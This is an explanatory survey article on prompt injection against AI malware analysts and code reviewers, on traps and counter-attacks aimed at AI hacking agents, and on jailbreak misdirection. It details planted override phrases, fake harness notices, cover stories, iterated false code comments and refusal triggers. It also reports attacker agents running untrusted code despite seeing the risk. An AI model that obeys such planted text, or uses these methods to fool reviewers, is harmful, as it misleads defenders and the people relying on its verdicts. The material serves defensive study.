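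Controlling the training data is probably the most promising defence against poisoning. Yang and colleagues advise developers to record where each file came from, limit the number of near-identical files, and examine files more closely when antivirus engines disagree or suddenly change their verdict. They did not test this advice. A limit on near-identical files would directly target their own method, which depends on many versions of one file. The limit would have to be strict, because five versions per target were enough to succeed more than half the time.

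Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, too many to check by hand. Developers can instead have analysts check only the most unusual files, an arrangement that *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) models. An attacker then cannot get a false label into the data, but can still submit harmless files built to shift what the detector learns.

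## The case that language-model analysts can be fooled

Language-model analysts share the weaknesses of trained detectors. Unlike those detectors, they can also be fooled by text in a malicious file that is addressed to them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C explains the problem by comparing it with an older attack on databases.

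In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and the website pastes it into a command of its own, which the database runs. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such second channel. It calculates which token is likely to come next from everything it has received:

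P(next token | security team's instructions, suspect file, answer so far)

A language model processes its instructions and the file it is analyzing in the same way. Training can make the model much more likely to follow the security team's instructions than any in the file, but it can't guarantee this. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never solve prompt injection as fully as they solved SQL injection.

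Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough, since the fix for SQL injection works every time if programmers apply it correctly. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. But malware detection has never met Willison's standard, and companies still buy antivirus software that misses some files. The standard makes more sense for a model that can delete files or send emails than for one that only gives an opinion.

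### How planted text works

The simplest method is for the malware's author to include a comment or unused text telling the model to forget its earlier instructions and report that the file is harmless. This works only if the model follows the file's instructions over the security team's, which developers now train models not to do.

An attacker can also make the analyst's session appear to have failed. When a model analyses a file with tools, the harness sends it the tools' output along with notices, such as a warning that a tool has timed out. The model receives all of this as text, so it may mistake text in the file for a notice and give up or start again from false data. Harnesses usually mark where a file begins and ends, but an attacker who guesses the closing mark can put it in the file, making whatever follows seem to come from the harness.

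Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) showed in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* that text added to a program can fool a language-model analyst. Their analyst used a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into readable code. In the program, they added text stating that the decompiler's output was faulty, followed by a "corrected" output that came from a different program. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then reported that a program that prints "Hello, World!" printed Fibonacci numbers. The same file also misled the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, though the researchers had tuned the text only on the small model. They tested only four small demonstration programs, so the experiment gives no useful success rate. They also note that a human analyst would easily spot such long and pointless text.

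An attacker can plant a *refusal trigger*, a request on a forbidden subject, in a file. Defenders also use these triggers against AI attackers. Even if the model recognises the trick, the request may set off its safety training or a separate filter, and the security team then gets a refusal instead of a verdict. The malware gets through if the team's software blocks only files that the model classifies as malicious, but stays blocked if the software releases only those classified as harmless.

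### Attempts in real malware

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished piece of Windows malware called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes instructions in it for AI readers to ignore all previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". When Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored this text and continued the analysis. Skynet displayed its collected data on the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and Check Point thought the malware might be an experiment.

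In March 2026, analysts at Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, caught a script containing thousands of lines of notices to "AI code reviewers". The notices, written in several languages, claimed that the code was legitimate and followed best practices. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the script as one of a wave that misused the service to relay internet traffic.

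Shai-Hulud is malware that steals developers' passwords and access keys and spreads through the software packages they publish. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that what appears to be the malware's full source code was posted on GitHub on May 12, 2026, signed "Love - TeamPCP" after the group behind it. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* identified an "Anthropic Magic String" in a suspected member's repository, meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing the material. The string is probably the one Anthropic publishes so that developers can test how their software handles a refusal. Dataminr (2026) lists refusal strings among TeamPCP's deliberate techniques. A fixed string is easier to find and remove before a model reads the file than a request about weapons, which can take any wording.

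A variant called Hades followed in June. The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, Python's public software library. SC Media reported 23 more package versions, aimed at people working in bioinformatics and AI. Some of the files contained a comment claiming that the AI reading it was in a mode without safety rules, along with text about biological and nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* says only that this "might" stop a cursory check.

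The most elaborate attempt is in Gaslight, the macOS backdoor with links to North Korea. It can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reports that the file also contains 38 false system messages, totaling 3.5 kilobytes. Some are false reports of an expired login token, exhausted memory and disk space, and repeated failures. Others are warnings about injection flaws, apparently meant to make a cautious model refuse to continue. The marks around the messages imitate those a harness puts around a file. SentinelLABS did not report testing the text on any model. VirusTotal's static engines had not flagged the file when the report was published, but nothing suggests that the false messages were the reason.

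Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (August 2026) reported on GuardBreaker, the request that ESET found. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting doesn't name any model or product that GuardBreaker got past.

None of these attempts shows that planted text got malware past a real company's AI. Skynet's text failed in Check Point's test, and Cloudflare caught the script with the notices. But the record is biased, because security companies write about the files they catch. If planted text had led an analyst to release a file, there might be no report.

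### Cover stories in malware

Controlled tests suggest that direct commands to the model are the smallest part of the problem. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on malware. Software extracted details from each file, such as the system functions it calls and any readable text, and the model judged the file benign, suspicious or malicious, or gave no firm verdict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of 50 Windows samples malicious. When the researchers added text telling the model to change its verdict, it judged none of the 35 benign.

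They then added a cover story instead, in a part of the file that never runs. The story presented the malware as a component of a real security product and gave innocent reasons for its behaviour. Security software also monitors programs, captures screens and starts with the computer, so the story fitted the evidence. Gemini now judged 30 of the 35 files benign. In the table, "not malicious" covers files that the model judged benign, called suspicious or did not classify.

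| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: not malicious | Linux: benign | Linux: not malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The two newer models never cleared a file, but they often called the Windows malware merely suspicious, which could lead a busy team to review it later. The table may overstate this effect, because the researchers chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may have called some of them suspicious even without the story.

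The story worked less well on Linux malware, much of which looked like software for taking over routers and other small devices. An early version that presented the file as an academic sample got 40% of the Windows files past Gemini, and one about an authorised penetration test got 51%. The story about a security product got 83% past, even without the false dates and version numbers that the researchers later added to support it.

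A better boundary between data and instructions would not stop this attack, because the file contains no instructions for the model. Gemini did what the security team asked but drew the wrong conclusion from false evidence. Choi and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the prompt that the attacker controlled the text in the file and that the model should verify its claims. With the warning, Gemini judged 15 of the 35 files benign, down from 29.

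### Comments that hide flaws in code

Companies also use language models to check new code for flaws before accepting it, and a dishonest contributor may want to get a flaw past the check. Two studies of false comments in code seem to contradict each other.

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models, the comments changed the detection rate by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or references to real standards, were no better at misleading the models.

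Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in a different paper also titled *ALIBI*, used false comments to get flaws past four detectors in 91% to 100% of cases. Their attacker was a language model that read the detector's explanation and wrote a comment to answer it. For example, if the detector reports that a function uses a memory address without checking that it exists, the attacker adds a comment claiming that another part of the program guarantees the address and that a verification tool has proved it. If the detector still finds the flaw, the attacker reads the new explanation and tries again, for up to five rounds of revision in ten styles of comment. About ten queries were enough to get more than half of the flaws past each detector.

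The studies' results probably differ because Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could use feedback from the detector to revise its comments, while Thornton's comments were fixed in advance. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried one fixed comment, it succeeded only 3% to 17% of the time. Their attacker could run the detector privately as often as it liked, which is realistic for a downloadable model but less so for a commercial service that limits queries or hides its reasoning. The detectors ran on small specialised models or on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old. Neither *ALIBI* paper tested an attacker who could revise the text against a leading model of 2026.

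Wu and Nita-Rotaru then tested defences. The table gives the share of flaws that got past each detector.

| Detector | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Code analysed without comments first | Dubious comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97% | 94% | 50% | 2.5% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91% | 94% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Vul-RAG | 95% | 42% | 50% | 0.4% |
| VulTrial | 100% | 99% | 96% | 0.6% |

Warning the detectors not to trust comments left three of the four almost as easy to fool. First analysing the code without its comments helped only if later steps kept the result. VulTrial stages a debate, and the model defending the code adopted the attacker's false claims. The last column shows the best results, but they come from an easier test. A separate model filtered out comments that it could not verify against the code, and the researchers tried only comments written to fool the detector. An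 attacker who could also practise against the filter might do better.

### The effect of file size

After finding the notices to AI reviewers, Cloudflare inserted similar ones into 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and made 18,400 requests to seven models. It concluded that the notices work best when they make up a small share of the file. The models caught 67% of the scripts without notices, 53% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 98% or more when they made up over a quarter.

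These groups contain different files, though, because twenty notices are a tiny part of a 3-megabyte script but a large part of a short one. Even without any notices, the models caught nearly every script under 500 kilobytes but only 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Weighting Cloudflare's results for each size group by the number of scripts in it gives a detection rate of about 67% both without notices and with 20 of them. The apparent benefit of small doses is probably mostly an effect of file size.

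One model was more vulnerable than the average suggests. Its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 notices, while most of the others stayed level or improved. With 1,000 notices, some leading models returned refusals or garbled text instead of a verdict. Still, an attacker would usually gain more by hiding a few malicious lines in a large, ordinary software library than by writing messages to the analyst.

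### Replies to the case

One defense is to keep a file's text away from the model's instructions. SentinelLABS advises developers to treat everything in a sample as hostile input and to be ready to keep some of it out of the model. This is fairly easy with scripts, because comments don't affect how they run and software can delete them. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them, but a difference of that size was not significant in Thornton's own test.

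Compiled programs contain no comments, and the text that remains, such as the address of the attacker's server, may be the best evidence of an attack. Choi and colleagues suggest checking the claims in a file before the model processes them. If the text names a company as the file's source, ordinary software can check whether the file carries that company's digital signature and mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. This should work well against false identities, but Choi and colleagues did not test it.

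One defense is to limit what the model can do. David C endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Check Point noted that some models used for malware analysis can run commands on the analyst's machine. The rule would bar them from doing so while reading malware. A company can also let the model raise a file's priority but never release it. The worst a fooled model can then do is leave the file where it would have been without the model. But people or other tools still have to clear all the harmless files, and saving that work is a major reason to use a model.

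One defence is to keep conventional tools running alongside the language model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru, who used comments to hide flaws, point out that ordinary code-checking tools can catch those flaws because they don't read comments. In Thornton's tests, giving the model such a tool's findings worked better than any other defence. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models caught 27 of 57 flaws they had missed before. The test favoured this defence, since Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could find every flaw in the set.

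Conventional tools can also fail on the files that fool the model. Choi and colleagues' changes got 10 of 39 samples past Windows Defender, which reacts to changes in a file's structure but does not interpret the cover story. Apple's built-in protection blocked Gaslight with a rule that matches only that exact file, so the rule would miss a slightly altered copy.

Defenders should treat a failed analysis as suspicious. BugsToday recommends that a refusal send the file for closer examination and never count as approval. The same should apply to garbled answers and analyses that stop early. This removes most of the benefit attackers get from refusal triggers and false error messages, and it adds little work if failures are rare. An attacker could still fill the queue for human review by submitting thousands of files that cause failures, as with floods of false alerts. Grouping near-identical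 files would help, and so would a second model with different safety rules.

Text planted to mislead an AI malware analyst can itself be evidence that a file is malicious, because few harmless programs contain messages to such analysts. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, and that these messages appear in 5% of the malicious files and 0.02% of the harmless ones. About seven files would contain a message, and five of them would be malicious, so finding one would raise the chance that a file is malicious from 1% to about 71%. Some models already reason this way. Claude Opus 4.7 treated the cover story itself as suspicious in many of Choi and colleagues' files, because real products rarely include text telling analysts why they are harmless.

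Software cannot reliably detect planted instructions by searching for known phrases because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Some harmless files also contain such text, including security researchers' test files and programs with notes for AI coding assistants. If planted text alone were enough to block a file, an attacker could get someone else's harmless package blocked by adding the text to it.

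## The case that AI attackers can be fooled

An AI attacker has only the network's replies to go on, so it acts on a false claim it believes, where a language-model analyst would give a wrong verdict. In a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* (2026), Guy Amir, chief executive of Vision Security, calls AI attackers greedy and unwary. Amir argues that they take any password or source code they see, while human intruders are more suspicious. Horizon3's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on tests of 21 models, similarly reports that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people.

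### Detecting an AI visitor

The mildest methods only try to find out what a visitor is. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put fake SSH servers on the internet at ten addresses, with domain names that suggested sensitive government work. They planted messages to language models in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. One message mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script can't work out the answer, and a person needs several seconds to read the message and type a reply. In the researchers' tests, agents running on GPT-4o usually replied within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor that answers correctly that fast is probably a language model. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because most ordinary scripts were just as fast.

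In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. One visitor who followed the planted messages often took more than ten seconds between commands, so was more likely a person. Even with no AI attackers, a test that wrongly flagged one interaction in a million would produce about eight detections, so the count is a weak estimate of how common AI attackers were in 2024. The timing test is probably less reliable now, because many newer models reason at length before each command.

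Developers now train models to ignore planted instructions, which weakens this method further. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that work without such instructions, by making visitors supply identifying details to get something they want. For example, a fake deployment service releases its keys only after the visitor names its model and writes a short record of the change it wants to make. Models word such records differently, so software can compare the text with samples from known models. Other checks identify the harness. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them, so an attempt to log in with a masked password reveals that kind of harness. If the decoy doesn't answer a request, the length of time the visitor waits before giving up shows the harness's time limit.

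The researchers measure how much a question reveals by how little the answers of different attackers overlap:

δ = average, over all pairs of attackers, of TV(answers of one, answers of the other)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if each answer is equally common from both attackers, and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose a form asks for a ticket number, and one model writes "none" 80% of the time and "N/A" 20% of the time, while another does the reverse. TV is then 0.6. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the defender can identify the right one from a single answer (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the time.

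With 15 candidate models, the full method identified the right one about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. With four candidate harnesses, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. A model outside the candidate set would be harder to identify, because the method compares writing only with samples from the candidate models. Knowing the model helps a defender because some traps work only on certain models.

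### Cloaks, lures and loops

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, describe 6 strategies and 15 techniques for interfering with an AI attacker. The techniques exploit weaknesses of language models such as biases, limited memory and the way they split text into tokens. In the documentation for their tool, CHeaT, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues sort them under the three words of the paper's title:

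- *Cloaking* uses misdirection to hide sensitive data.
- *Honey* means canaries designed to attract language models and expose them.
- *Traps* stall, confuse or crash the attacker, for example by leading it into a loop in which every step calls for another.

CHeaT inserts all of these into text that a network already contains. Most of the techniques don't rely on prompt injection, so they can work on a model that ignores planted instructions.

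The researchers tested the tool on 11 capture-the-flag machines, which are practice targets with deliberate flaws and a hidden secret to find, and it protected all of them. That is a strong result, but a defence that works on 80% of such machines would still protect all 11 about 9% of the time. Practice machines also suit this kind of defence because each is a small target with a planned route to the secret, where a defender can place a trap. A company's network has many routes, and the defender doesn't know most of them.

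### Decoys that a language model runs

Defenders have long had to choose between cheap simulated honeypots and real machines, which are more convincing but riskier. A language model offers an alternative. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) gave a model the specification of a web application, which lists the requests it accepts and what they do. An otherwise empty server passed each of the attacker's requests to the model, which made up a reply. There was no real application for the attacker to break into.

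The researchers simulated 16 applications and gave the attacker a goal for each, such as changing an administrator's password or deleting a database table. The attackers were the researchers' own simple agent and two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Each could spend up to $10 per run and could give up if the goal seemed impossible. In most tests, the attackers could also report that they had found a honeypot.

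On average, the attackers sent 78.5 requests to the simulated applications and 30.7 to simple decoys that followed fixed rules. In most cases they recognised the simulation well under 40% of the time. The decoys also cost less to run than most of the attackers. To check that the attackers were competent, the researchers had them attack working versions of the same applications, some with flaws and some without.

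In one variation, the researchers told the decoy to convince the attacker that the application was secure. This made the interactions much longer, although it might have been expected to drive attackers away. In another variation, the decoy replied faster, and attackers recognised it more often.

More requests give a defender more to study, but they aren't evidence that any real system was safer. Each attacker in the experiment had only one target. A framework like ARTEX runs several agents at once, so one of them could spend an hour on a decoy while the others kept attacking other targets.

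### Context bombs

Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, found in an earlier study that canaries reliably detected AI attackers but left little time to react. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the best models took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average, and that the canaries gave defenders about eight minutes' head start. Tracebit wanted a canary that would also halt the attacker, so it developed the context bomb, which contains a refusal trigger similar to those malware authors plant for AI analysts.

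Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs with five models in a copy of a company's account on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The account held about 300 resources and had weaknesses that allowed ten routes of attack. Each model received a low-level access key and orders to explore everything and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some runs, the account contained one decoy password with a context bomb in it. The context bomb cut the share of runs in which the attacker gained administrator access from 57% to 5%, and the share in which it completed any of the ten routes from 91% to 15%.

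| Model | Measure | Without context bomb | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any route completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Any route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any route completed | 80% | 22% |

If Tracebit spread the runs evenly, each percentage is based on about 15 runs. An attacker with a true success rate of 10% would fail 15 times in a row about one time in five, so the zeros don't mean that the attack became impossible. The test also had no runs with an ordinary canary in place of the context bomb. An ordinary canary probably wouldn't have caused such a large drop, but it might have caused part of it.

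#### Making the text work in a long context

A string that makes a model refuse in a short test often fails during an attack. In the test, the forbidden subject makes up most of what the model reads. By the time an AI attacker finds a decoy password, it may have read 40,000 tokens of commands and output. A 50-token string is then about 0.1% of the text, and the model is more likely to overlook it.

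Tracebit built a program to find strings that still worked. It placed candidates in a small simulated account and gave an agent routine maintenance jobs that would lead it to them. Most candidates failed, and only the best went on to the full test. Adding a prompt-injection technique, such as a warning marked as urgent, often helped. The string's subject also had to suit the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped Claude and Gemini, while Chinese text about subjects politically sensitive in China often stopped Chinese models running on Chinese providers' servers.

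Context bombs can also stop a company's own AI tools. Tracebit suggests choosing triggers for models that the company doesn't use. It also notes that an agent with a specific job is less likely to open a decoy password than an intruder who reads every password in the account. A defender can encode the text to avoid alarming staff who find it. In early tests, encoded strings still triggered a refusal in about 90% of cases, because the models decoded them.

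#### Models without guardrails

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that context bombs work only on models with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines. Tracebit did not test models with their safety training removed, OpenAI's models, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos. Fable 5 could not be tested because its guardrails kept it from carrying out the attack. Tracebit tested the Opus model under an exemption that Anthropic grants for security work.

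A model can have few guardrails about hacking and still refuse other subjects. DeepSeek's models, for example, readily work for ARTEX's operators, yet context bombs stopped most of the DeepSeek runs in Tracebit's study. In the example that Tracebit shows, the refusal is an error message from DeepSeek's service, which suggests that a filter on the provider's servers halted the run. An attacker who downloads the model would avoid such a filter, so Schneier's objection probably applies to ordinary downloaded models as well as to ones deliberately stripped of their guardrails. Running a large model privately takes money and effort, so context bombs may keep working on less committed attackers.

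### False leads and wasted work

Traps that mislead or delay an attacker don't rely on guardrails. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tested nine such traps on seven models, individually and all together, in 773 runs of up to two hours each. One trap offered encrypted material that took work to crack. Another was a recovery service that made the attacker wait and retry. In response to a third, GLM-5.3 wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." The account already contained ordinary canaries, so the comparison measured the added effect of the traps.

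| | Canaries only | With all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Only part of the 23-fold rise in cost came from runs becoming more expensive. Depending on the model, a run cost 1.6 to 3.9 times as much with the traps, and the rest of the increase came from runs that achieved less. A cost of $31 will hardly deter an attacker who wants customer data. Tracebit itself considers the wasted money less important than keeping attackers from their goal, because some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts in parallel.

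Deception can also delay an attacker without stopping it. With the encryption trap alone, GLM-5.3 took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4, but it still reached it in all ten runs. The delay would help a security team that responds within half an hour but would make little difference to one that reads its alerts the next morning.

A fake penetration-testing report that described resources with real flaws as canaries had a much larger effect on some models. With the report as the only trap, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some of them believed the warnings and stopped early. The report uses the same disguise as the signalling games in which defenders make real systems look like decoys, and it exploits an attacker's caution. Such a report may work better the more an operator warns a model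 about honeypots.

The report also lists the defender's weak points, so it is dangerous if the attacker doesn't believe it. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, an interactive version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached objectives sooner when the report was present. Astra was the hardest model to stop. With all nine traps, it still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, though it spent 81 minutes per run instead of 9 and completed fewer than half as many objectives. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

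The harness seems to matter as well, so a defender can't infer how an attacker will behave from its model alone. In November the company repeated the test with AntiFox, a variant of ARTEX, and six models. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that the attackers reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps and in 11 of 59 with all nine traps. Astra fell from 8 successes in 10 runs in October to none in 10, while GLM-5.3 rose from 2 in 10 to 5 in 9. With about ten runs per model, some of this could be chance, but the change for Astra is too large for that.

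Tracebit sells these traps and designed both the account and the scoring. It excluded runs that ended in refusals, provider blocks or technical failures, so failures the traps didn't cause don't count in their favor. The company argues that it will be very difficult to train a model to attack well without falling for deception, because an attacker has to follow promising leads to find anything. It admits that it is biased on the question.

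### Counter-attack

An attacker that runs whatever it finds can also end up running the defender's code. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system built to exploit this. Mantis adds decoys to a real server, including a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious flaw. AI attackers tend to try these weaknesses because they are common in hacking contests, and models are trained on many accounts of those contests.

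Mantis holds back its planted instructions until the attacker has exploited a decoy. By then the visitor's hostile intent is fairly clear, and the researchers found that models were easier to steer once they had made some progress. A person looking at the same page or terminal can't see the instructions. In the milder mode, the instructions lead the attacker through an endless series of pointless actions and make it read as much text as possible, which raises its costs. In the aggressive mode, they get it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

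The researchers counted a success only if the attack failed and the sabotage also worked. By that standard, Mantis was over 95% effective against attackers running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the method depends on the model obeying a stranger's instructions.

A test from November 2026 suggests that planting instructions for AI attackers no longer works well, but that counter-attacking them still does. NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, built seven honeypots, called ArtexPot, for the AI hacking tool ARTEX. It planted eight direct instructions in the honeypots, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). ARTEX downloaded seven of the instructions and followed none.

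The honeypots offered things an attacker wants, such as passwords or source code, in a form that ran NebuSec's code when ARTEX handled them in the usual way. They contained no instructions to the model. According to David, one honeypot exploited a flaw in a standard tool that ARTEX uses, three hid code in data that the agent routinely opens, and three put working passwords behind the defender's own software, which the attacker had to run. With the last three, NebuSec says, the agent saw the risk and went ahead because the reward was real. Similarly, false evidence misleads language-model analysts more than direct commands do.

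NebuSec tested six of the honeypots on an unmodified copy of ARTEX 0.3.15, with three runs for each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. NebuSec's code ran in 33 of the 36 runs, once after 27 seconds. A run counted as a success only if NebuSec could then complete four more tasks inside ARTEX's container, the walled-off environment where the software runs. After studying the first results, the company designed the seventh honeypot, which worked in all eight of its runs.

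The container held the operator's database passwords, the key for the operator's AI model and the key that protects ARTEX's control console. NebuSec did not show that its code could escape the container to the host machine. The success rate also applies only to traps that the company chose, against one version of ARTEX with its default settings. An operator could remove much of the risk by running each task in a disposable container without passwords. NebuSec published its code despite the concern that attackers would use it to fix ARTEX. According to 葉, its spokesperson answered that secrecy is no lasting defence.

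Baldur Security, a Danish company that tests clients' defences, reached a similar result separately. It planted what looked like a leaked key, which led ARTEX to a script. The model, GLM-5.3, at first refused to run the script without inspecting it. Baldur's server then returned misleading errors that made the task look like routine troubleshooting, and the model ran the script. This was a single recorded run, so it shows only that the refusal can be overcome.

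### The law on striking back

US and UK computer-misuse law treats decoys and counter-attacks very differently. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, or deliberately damaging one by sending it code. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids making a computer do anything with the aim of gaining access that one knows to be unauthorised. It also forbids unauthorised acts by anyone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so.

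A company that puts false files and fake services on its own network does none of this. Intruders sometimes complain of entrapment, but in US law that defence applies when government agents induce someone to commit a crime. A private company is not a government agent, and its decoy doesn't induce anyone to break in. But privacy and interception laws may limit what the company can record, and it could be liable if an intruder uses a badly isolated honeypot to attack someone else.

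Running code on an attacker's machine carries more legal risk, because neither act has a general exception for victims who strike back. Members of the US Congress proposed a limited one in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, in 2017 and again in 2019, but it did not pass. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that took defensive measures on their own networks, but it excluded measures that gave unauthorised access to anyone else's. Victims have little more protection if the attacker's machine is abroad, since the US act can cover foreign computers and the other country will usually have a similar law.

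The attacker's AI may have chosen to download and run the code, but that doesn't excuse the defender any more than a person's decision to open an infected attachment excuses whoever wrote the malware. Under the UK act, access is unauthorised unless someone entitled to control it has consented, and an ARTEX operator has hardly consented to a takeover. Limiting what the code does after the takeover may not help either. NebuSec designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect, but the basic UK offence doesn't require damage. NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions, David reports. For the same reason, Pasquini and colleagues say that methods such as Mantis's aggressive mode are not generally applicable.

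The law also protects bystanders. Attackers often work from hijacked machines, so a counter-attack may hit another victim. Some ARTEX users are penetration testers with permission to be on the network, and a trap can't distinguish them from criminals.

Context bombs and false leads carry much less legal risk. They give the defender no access to the attacker's machine, and the attacker has to break in to read them. A prosecutor could conceivably argue that a trap built to exhaust a machine impairs it, but the attacker can stop at any time.

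Another of Baldur's tricks is harder to classify legally. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, describes how the company pointed what looked like one of its own addresses back to the attacker's machine, so that ARTEX used its tokens scanning itself. Baldur didn't run code on that machine or gain access to it. However, the UK offence of impairing a computer also covers causing someone else to impair one, so a defender who used the trick to make an attacker's tool damage its own machine might be committing that offence.

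## AI models that give false answers to their attackers

A language model can mislead an attacker by giving false answers. Attackers try to *jailbreak* models, which means getting them to break their safety rules, such as a rule against explaining how to make a weapon.

### How an automated search goes wrong

Programs that do this in bulk also use the judge model to guide the search. The judge scores each reply, for example from 1 for a refusal to 10 for a full answer. If the score is low, the attacking model tries to improve the request. If the score is high, the program records a success and either stops or uses the request as a pattern for new ones.

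A refusal helps the attacker because it is easy to recognise and shows that the last request needs changing. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack program called PAIR against a filter that rejects suspicious requests. Of the successful attacks, 12% got through at the first step and 80% had done so by the fourth. The sample appears to include only attacks that eventually succeeded, so it doesn't show how much the refusals helped and how much was due to trying again.

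A *false success* is a harmless reply that the judge scores as a success. If the program stops at the first success, it ends with a worthless answer, and if it continues, it bases its next requests on a request that failed. The attacker learns of the mistake only by checking the reply, which is slow to do by hand.

A false answer does not have to be subtle. Conference slides on *Training with Honeypots* show a reply to a request for help writing hate mail. The reply recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and tells the user to post the letter to the wind. Four widely used automated judges rated the reply harmful, but a human did not.

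Judges also mistake harmful replies for harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that changing a reply's wrapping while leaving its harmful content intact fooled every general-purpose language model it tested as a judge, but not a classifier trained for the job. However, one such classifier, Llama Guard, accepted 98% of the misleading replies as real successes in the tests described next.

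### How much a false success can protect

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculate what an attacker can achieve against each kind of defence. Both work at Keysight, which sells security products. They take the worst case for the defender, in which every request would produce a harmful answer if nothing stopped it. In the notation used here, the defence misses a share d of harmful replies, and the attacker's judge recognises a share a of those. If the defence blocks everything it detects, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

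1 − (1 − da)ᴺ

With d = 5% and a = 97%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A better filter only increases the number of attempts needed.

Now suppose the defence replaces each harmful reply it detects with a misleading one, and the judge accepts a share g of these. The share of accepted replies that are real is

r = da / [da + g(1 − d)]

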